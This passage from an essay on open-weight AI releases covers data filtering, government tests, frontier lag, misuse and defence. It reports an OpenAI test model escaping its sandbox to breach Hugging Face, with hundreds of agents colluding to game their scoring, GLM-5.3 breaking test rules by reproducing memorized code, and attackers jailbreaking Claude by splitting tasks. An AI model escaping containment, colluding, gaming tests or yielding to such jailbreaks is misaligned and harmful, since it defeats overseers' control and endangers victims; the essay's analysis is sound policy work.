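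The largest model had four to five times as many parameters as the second largest and cost three to six times as much to restore. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost perhaps $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a casual user but not an organized group. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary, though most protein data is already public.

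Other results suggest that filtering can also fail. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Its experiments suggested that the model had still learned something about how harmful different influenza strains are. The researchers calibrated that test on only 37 examples, so the finding is tentative. It also fits poorly with the protein study, in which models had to see a family of viruses to become good at predicting it. When OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable closed model trained without that cut.

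Filtering is still the best known safeguard for openly released weights. It partly avoids the choice between releasing a model and keeping it closed, because a developer could publish a model with general abilities but without a narrow set of dangerous facts. However, it only makes attacks somewhat harder.

### Government tests of open models

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, so independent checks are useful. CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese open-weight models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, still trailed the leading American models, and in April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model at its release, is the most detailed. The scores below are percentages.

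| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The open model was close to the closed ones on questions with short answers and far behind on long practical tasks. So a wide gap in hacking does not show that open models are equally far behind in biology, where the danger may come partly from good answers to hard questions. Meta's own tests in April were consistent with this, with an open model ahead of Muse Spark on biological threats.

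The table also overstates what the closed models offer an attacker, because CAISI measured their full ability by switching off the outer safeguards that the public versions have. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around the refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated bad intention, so an attacker could leave out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI treated these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

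Kimi K3, also from Moonshot AI, followed in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% at building browser attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network that OpenAI gave it, but those were different networks, so the results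 are not strictly comparable.

Even a success rate of one in ten is worrying for a defender, because an attacker can keep trying. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full-length run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with closed models of similar ability. However, the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone had already given it access and directed it to attack.

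The institutes published this assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, whereas CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after anyone could download that model. Only a test published before a release can influence it, though neither institute had the power to stop this one.

### Why a release is different from access

Tests of safeguards confirm that people who hold a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that UK AISI had seen model safeguards improve substantially over two years, but less progress in protecting open-weight models. UK AISI said the release of highly capable hacking models creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

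This weakens Altman's 2015 answer about Dr. Evil, which relied on a comparison with human society. Societies contain their bad members partly by taking things away from them, as when police confiscate weapons or banks close accounts. Once Dr. Evil has the weights, nobody can take them back, and the good majority can only defend itself against what he does with them. Papers and code can't be recalled either, but he would have needed a great deal of money and skill to turn them into a working model.

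A company can't take back weights it has released, so it also has to predict how people will use the model for as long as copies exist, including with tools that nobody has built yet. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools in their tests and acknowledged that better ones might have improved gpt-oss's results. UK AISI thought its own tests probably slightly understated what the open models could do. If better tools do improve results, a model that barely passes a test at release may fail the same test a year later with identical weights.

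The permanence of an open release is a reason to leave a wide margin below any danger limit, but not a reason never to release. Most models soon fall behind newer ones, after which recalling them would achieve little. UK AISI also counts permanence as part of the benefit, since users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw. The hard cases are the strongest open models in a dangerous field, where a marginal-risk comparison with earlier models is least reassuring.

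### Half of the equation

None of these experiments tested a long campaign. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, for four hours at a time, and did not have to obtain materials in secret or set up a laboratory. Real attackers might spend years on a plan. A model could be more useful to them because they would have time to learn from its mistakes, or less useful because their hardest problems might be money, secrecy and discipline.

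The trial also provides little evidence about skilled groups. Most of the novices were probably not yet skilled enough to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". A trained biologist can recognize a wrong sequence and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggested this as one reason other researchers had found AI useful to trained scientists when it did so little for beginners. If they are right, the biggest gains go to people whom no public trial has tested on comparable tasks. That gap is justified, because a realistic trial would amount to practice for an attack.

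Wide access was also supposed to help defenders, but these experiments hardly measured that. In the illustration with twenty flaws, the abilities that Wallace and colleagues, CAISI and UK AISI measured bear on the share of flaws attackers find, not the share defenders fix. None of the experiments included a team defending the network, so the results are not enough to tell whether Kimi K3 made hospitals safer or less safe.

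Testing whether open models help defenders would be less dangerous than most of these experiments. Researchers could give an open model to the technicians of fifty small hospitals, leave another fifty with only their usual tools, and count how many known security flaws each group had closed after three months. If Zuckerberg is right about defenders, the hospitals with the model should close many more. The same should happen if Howard is right that restricting the full model would leave the public worse protected. If they closed no more than the other group, because they lacked staff or could not switch their machines off, wide access would be helping mainly people without those constraints.

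## The record of released models: lag, compute, misuse and defence

Without a trial of that kind, the best evidence about wide access comes from what people have done with released models. Since 2023, developers have published the weights of models that trail the best closed models by a measurable time, and people have used the open models both to attack and to defend computer systems.

### How far open models trail closed ones

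The frontier lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To measure it, researchers give both kinds of model the same tests and combine the results into one score. For each open-weight model, they find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 4 November 2026, scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

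Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applies this method to its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests of general ability on one scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to hacking. UK AISI compared models on its own hacking tests.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
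| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best open models, on average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Best since January, on average | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

These measurements do not show a clear trend. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap in hacking had narrowed by the middle of 2026. Its new range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far into a simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 could mean that the gap has widened again, or only that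 he used different tests.

The measurements are also too rough to detect a one-month change in the lag. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If Kimi's true score were two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were four points higher, the lag would be about two and a half months.

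A lag counted in months can also make open models look closer than they are. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Both figures can be right because closed models improve in jumps. If an open model only just passes the old frontier, its lag is counted from the date of the next jump, even if it covers only part of that jump. So an open model may be four months behind and still need considerably longer to match the score of the best closed model on sale.

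The lag also grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December. If every new leading open model arrived 64 days behind and the next one followed 100 days later, the lag would average 114 days over time. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the leading laboratories' private models than the public lag shows.

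### Whether a few months counts as level

Altman's argument needs many AIs of roughly equal strength, so it matters how much ability a lag of a few months represents. If ability doubles every *d* months, a model that trails by *L* months has 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the leader's ability. With a doubling time of four months, a model four months behind has half the leader's ability, and one seven months behind has 30%. Several such models together might still restrain the leader. If ability doubled every month, a model four months behind would have 6% of the leader's ability, and it would take sixteen of them to equal the leader even if they combined their abilities perfectly.

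Closed models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026. UK AISI counted the gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen since testing began. In July the open model Kimi K3 was still well short of that level, and it was unclear whether open models would close the gap or fall further behind.

Open models closed some of the gap within five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic found that it produced complete attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Barry's broader measure suggests a wider gap. A lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

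Another test gave reason for caution about such scores. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model used code memorized from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It might do worse on private software it had never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so this does not explain the narrow gap between GLM-5.3 and its rivals.

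So far, the gradual-progress premise has held up better than Alexander feared in 2015. A large jump did not give its developer a permanent lead. But the leaders kept advancing while their followers caught up, and the record covers only jumps that left followers a few months to respond.

The leaders also have some control over the lag. Other developers can distil a strong closed model unless the laboratory that made it keeps it entirely to itself. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several of those laboratories deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation, and that stricter American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. It said the likely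 result was a lag of up to nine months.

### Chinese laboratories become the main suppliers

Meta was the leading supplier of open weights when Zuckerberg published his 2024 letter. By Raschka's measure, its largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind the closed frontier at release. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was further behind, at 130 days, but it could reason through hard problems at length, as only a few closed models then could, and its licence let any company use it. Meta did not regain its lead in open weights with Llama 4 that spring.

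Chinese companies then pulled ahead of American ones in open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, five points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. That November, CAISI reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were at the global open-weight frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) dismissed R1 as a model that nobody used for valuable work, which is probably too harsh, but judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

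The White House responded in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan. It said that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values" and that open models had geostrategic value because they might become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to release weights, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get access to large-scale computing. It also told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

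Altman supported open models to spread power among individuals, so that no single holder could dominate the rest. The plan supports them so that people everywhere will use American models and America will not lose influence to China. Both aims lead to published weights, which benefit programmers who download them. But a government that wants open models for influence has no reason to want its rivals' models to spread too, or to welcome a model that makes citizens harder to govern. If one country's models became the standard everywhere, the result would be closer to the concentration of power the founders feared.

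Competition between the United States and China has some of the effect Altman wanted. Neither government can now cut the world off from good open models, so a company in Nigeria or Brazil is less exposed to a decision in Washington or Beijing than it would be if all the best models were closed. The competition gives less support to LeCun's argument for a variety of AI assistants. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that the developers of the default open models are subject to Beijing's content rules. Users can retrain those models, but most will use them as released.

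The supply of open models also depends on a handful of companies, any of which could stop releasing them. The Manhattan Institute criticizes American releases as one-off events that developers cannot plan around. It proposes that laboratories release capable open versions on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for legal protection when they cooperate against theft and distillation. Chinese companies are not reliable suppliers either. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 only through an API. A company that catches up with its competitors has a reason to sell access to its models instead of releasing them, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

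American companies have recovered a little. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days behind the closed frontier, and took the American lead in open weights from Meta, which had claimed it in October. Raschka put Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Who can run and improve the models

The largest open models need a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 44 of the best home graphics cards, and running the model needs more memory still, so almost nobody will run it at home.

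People can run strong models at home, but these models are smaller than the best ones and arrive later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier or less. In late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, one of the best such models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. Scores on the index are not proportional to ability, so Fable is not three times as capable as Qwen. But the gap in scores between Qwen and Kimi was larger than the gap between Kimi and Fable.

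Most users of the big open models therefore rent them from companies with servers, which can log their requests as OpenAI or Anthropic would. But several companies can offer the same weights, so a customer whose provider raises its price or closes their account can switch providers without changing models. According to the Manhattan Institute, competition between hosts also pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Some developers limit this competition. Moonshot AI requires qualifying companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, much as Meta does with Muse Spark Open.

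Improving models at the frontier is far more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about a ninetieth of Grok 4's total and an eleventh of GPT-5's. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index a little over six months after Grok 4's release.

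Following is therefore much cheaper than leading, which supports the access premise. It also fits Bostrom's expectation that openness would produce a crowd of developers close behind the leader. But copying last year's model cheaply does not help a follower reach next year's first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, much of it for AI, according to the Financial Times. Sutskever had guessed in 2017 that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly that of a nuclear reactor.

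Compute also limits the companies that supply open weights. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 50 quadrillion when running models. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips anyway, so Chinese laboratories may still be able to build open models but find it harder to keep up.

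So downloadable weights have let many more people use AI but have done little to spread the ability to improve it. This matters for Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will have more compute than attackers. Defenders do have more in total, but most of it belongs to a few companies that can decide whom to defend. A hospital, for example, has no right to use Meta's data centres.

### Attacks with open and closed models

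The best-documented AI-run espionage campaign used a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers got around Claude's training by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

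That August, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. In both cases Anthropic banned the accounts, which a developer of open weights could not have done, but the safeguards on its closed model had failed to prevent the attacks.

Cases that involve open models are harder to find. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used a Qwen model to generate commands as it ran, and linked the software with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence group. The software accessed the model through Hugging Face's hosting service rather than running a private copy, which left a trace for investigators. The clearest harm from privately run models is the production of sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders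 were using open image generators on their own computers to make such images.

Anthropic and OpenAI can look for misuse among their customers and publish what they find, but nobody can do the same for downloaded models, so these reports do not show that attackers mostly use closed models. If criminals carried out 100 attacks with each kind of model, and investigators identified the model in 20% of the closed cases and 2% of the open ones, the public would hear of 20 attacks with closed models and two with open ones.

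Victims can't fill this gap, because they usually can't tell from an attack which model produced it. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and still did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or a downloaded one. OpenAI could later identify the model because the model was its own. If a criminal had run an open model on a private server, Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was.

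Under-reporting does not show that open models cause most attacks either. Closed models have been better at hacking and need no special hardware, so an attacker who can avoid a ban has good reason to prefer them. That preference should weaken as open models improve. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it and completed three, Irregular's best result for an open model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques usually defeated the model's safeguards but not those on Anthropic's own models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers had found earlier open models similarly easy to misuse.

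The record is therefore weak evidence for the good-majority premise. No known attack with an open model has caused a catastrophe, which counts against the most alarming forecasts of 2023. But the strongest open models were weaker than the strongest closed ones throughout this period, and nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The attacker in the July 2026 case was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, reports that an OpenAI model, acting without human direction, escaped from the sealed environment where it was taking a hacking test. It used a previously unknown flaw and stolen credentials to run its own code on Hugging Face's systems.

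Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of the break-in. The agents entered through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Over a weekend they collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines. They reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts, which many other organizations download.

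OpenAI commissioned outside reviews, including one by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them. The techniques were ordinary to a security specialist. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identified the intruder's speed and independence as what was new.

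This case fits neither of the dangers that Altman described to Levy. No Dr. Evil figure gave the order. OpenAI is one of several leading laboratories, so its AI was not vastly stronger than everyone else's, and the victim survived. The company made a mistake about control, although it had every reason to avoid one. The control premise was false here, and it would still have been false if every citizen had owned a copy of the same model.

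Hundreds of AIs were involved, but they did not keep one another in check. They shared a developer and a task, and once some of them found a way out, others joined in. Altman's argument requires AIs that differ enough to oppose each other, but Bostrom had warned that openness might make AIs alike. On the other hand, closed development failed here, since keeping the weights secret did not contain the model.

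Open models can break rules too. In one set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although the testers had explicitly forbidden it. This is much less serious than breaking into a company, but the cause is similar, since in both cases a model broke limits that people had set to get a good result on a test.

### What the open model did in the response

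In his August essay, Zuckerberg cited the incident as evidence for open release. He wrote that companies like Hugging Face had relied on "widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's account supports part of this claim.

Hugging Face's staff used an open model to understand the attack, which AI-assisted monitoring had already detected. The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, and first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials that the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual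 days.

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, and its account does not credit GLM-5.2 or any other model with that work. The company also improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack, and a faster alert might have helped more.

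Even so, using an open-weights model instead of a hosted service did help. Nobody could block the work, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so this restraint makes its account more credible.

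Closed providers could fix part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would not help defenders who can't send secret data to another company, who lack the provider's approval, or who need help outside working hours.

Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has its own powerful hardware and staff who know open models well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system which stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the non-profit SaferAI, thought this overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. The two disagree about whether slower organizations can respond as well as Hugging Face did, and one good response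 by a skilled company does not settle that.

An AI from one developer helped people deal with AIs from another, roughly as Altman had predicted. But experts directed that AI, and it worked on the record of an attack that had already succeeded.

### Early access for selected defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to strengthen defenders differently, by giving them a powerful model before attackers have anything like it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. The public version refuses advanced requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

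This approach suits the lag between a closed model and its open equivalent, which UK AISI describes as preparation time for defenders. Running a model before attackers do helps only if defenders also have time to install the repairs, as the example with twenty flaws showed. If half of the unrepaired computers receive a repair each month, about 29% will have it after two weeks and 97% after five months.

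When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was responsible, but probably too short for most organizations to do anything useful with it. The five months that defenders had from Mythos Preview did them more good.

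Finding ten thousand vulnerabilities does not repair them, and publishing a repair can help attackers. Open source projects publish fixes in their code before every user receives the update, so an attacker can study a fix to locate the vulnerability. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. With strong models available, Zuckerberg's argument from the security of open source depends on updates reaching users before attackers have studied the fix.

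Selective access also gives a few companies the power to decide who counts as a defender. Howard objected to this kind of arrangement in 2023. A firm that maintains widely used software is an obvious choice, and its repairs protect everyone who installs them, including hospitals unknown to Anthropic. But those repairs don't protect a water company's custom software. Hugging Face, a fairly prominent company, was blocked when it turned to closed models in an emergency. The programme also doesn't protect anyone against the laboratory that runs it, and the intruder in July came from a laboratory.

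A developer could combine early access with open release by giving defenders a head start and publishing the weights once similar open models exist, as long as defenders have used the time. However, no single developer controls how long the head start lasts. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview indefinitely, but the defenders with access to it lost their head start when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release covers certain closed models and, according to The Next Web, reportedly leaves out open ones.
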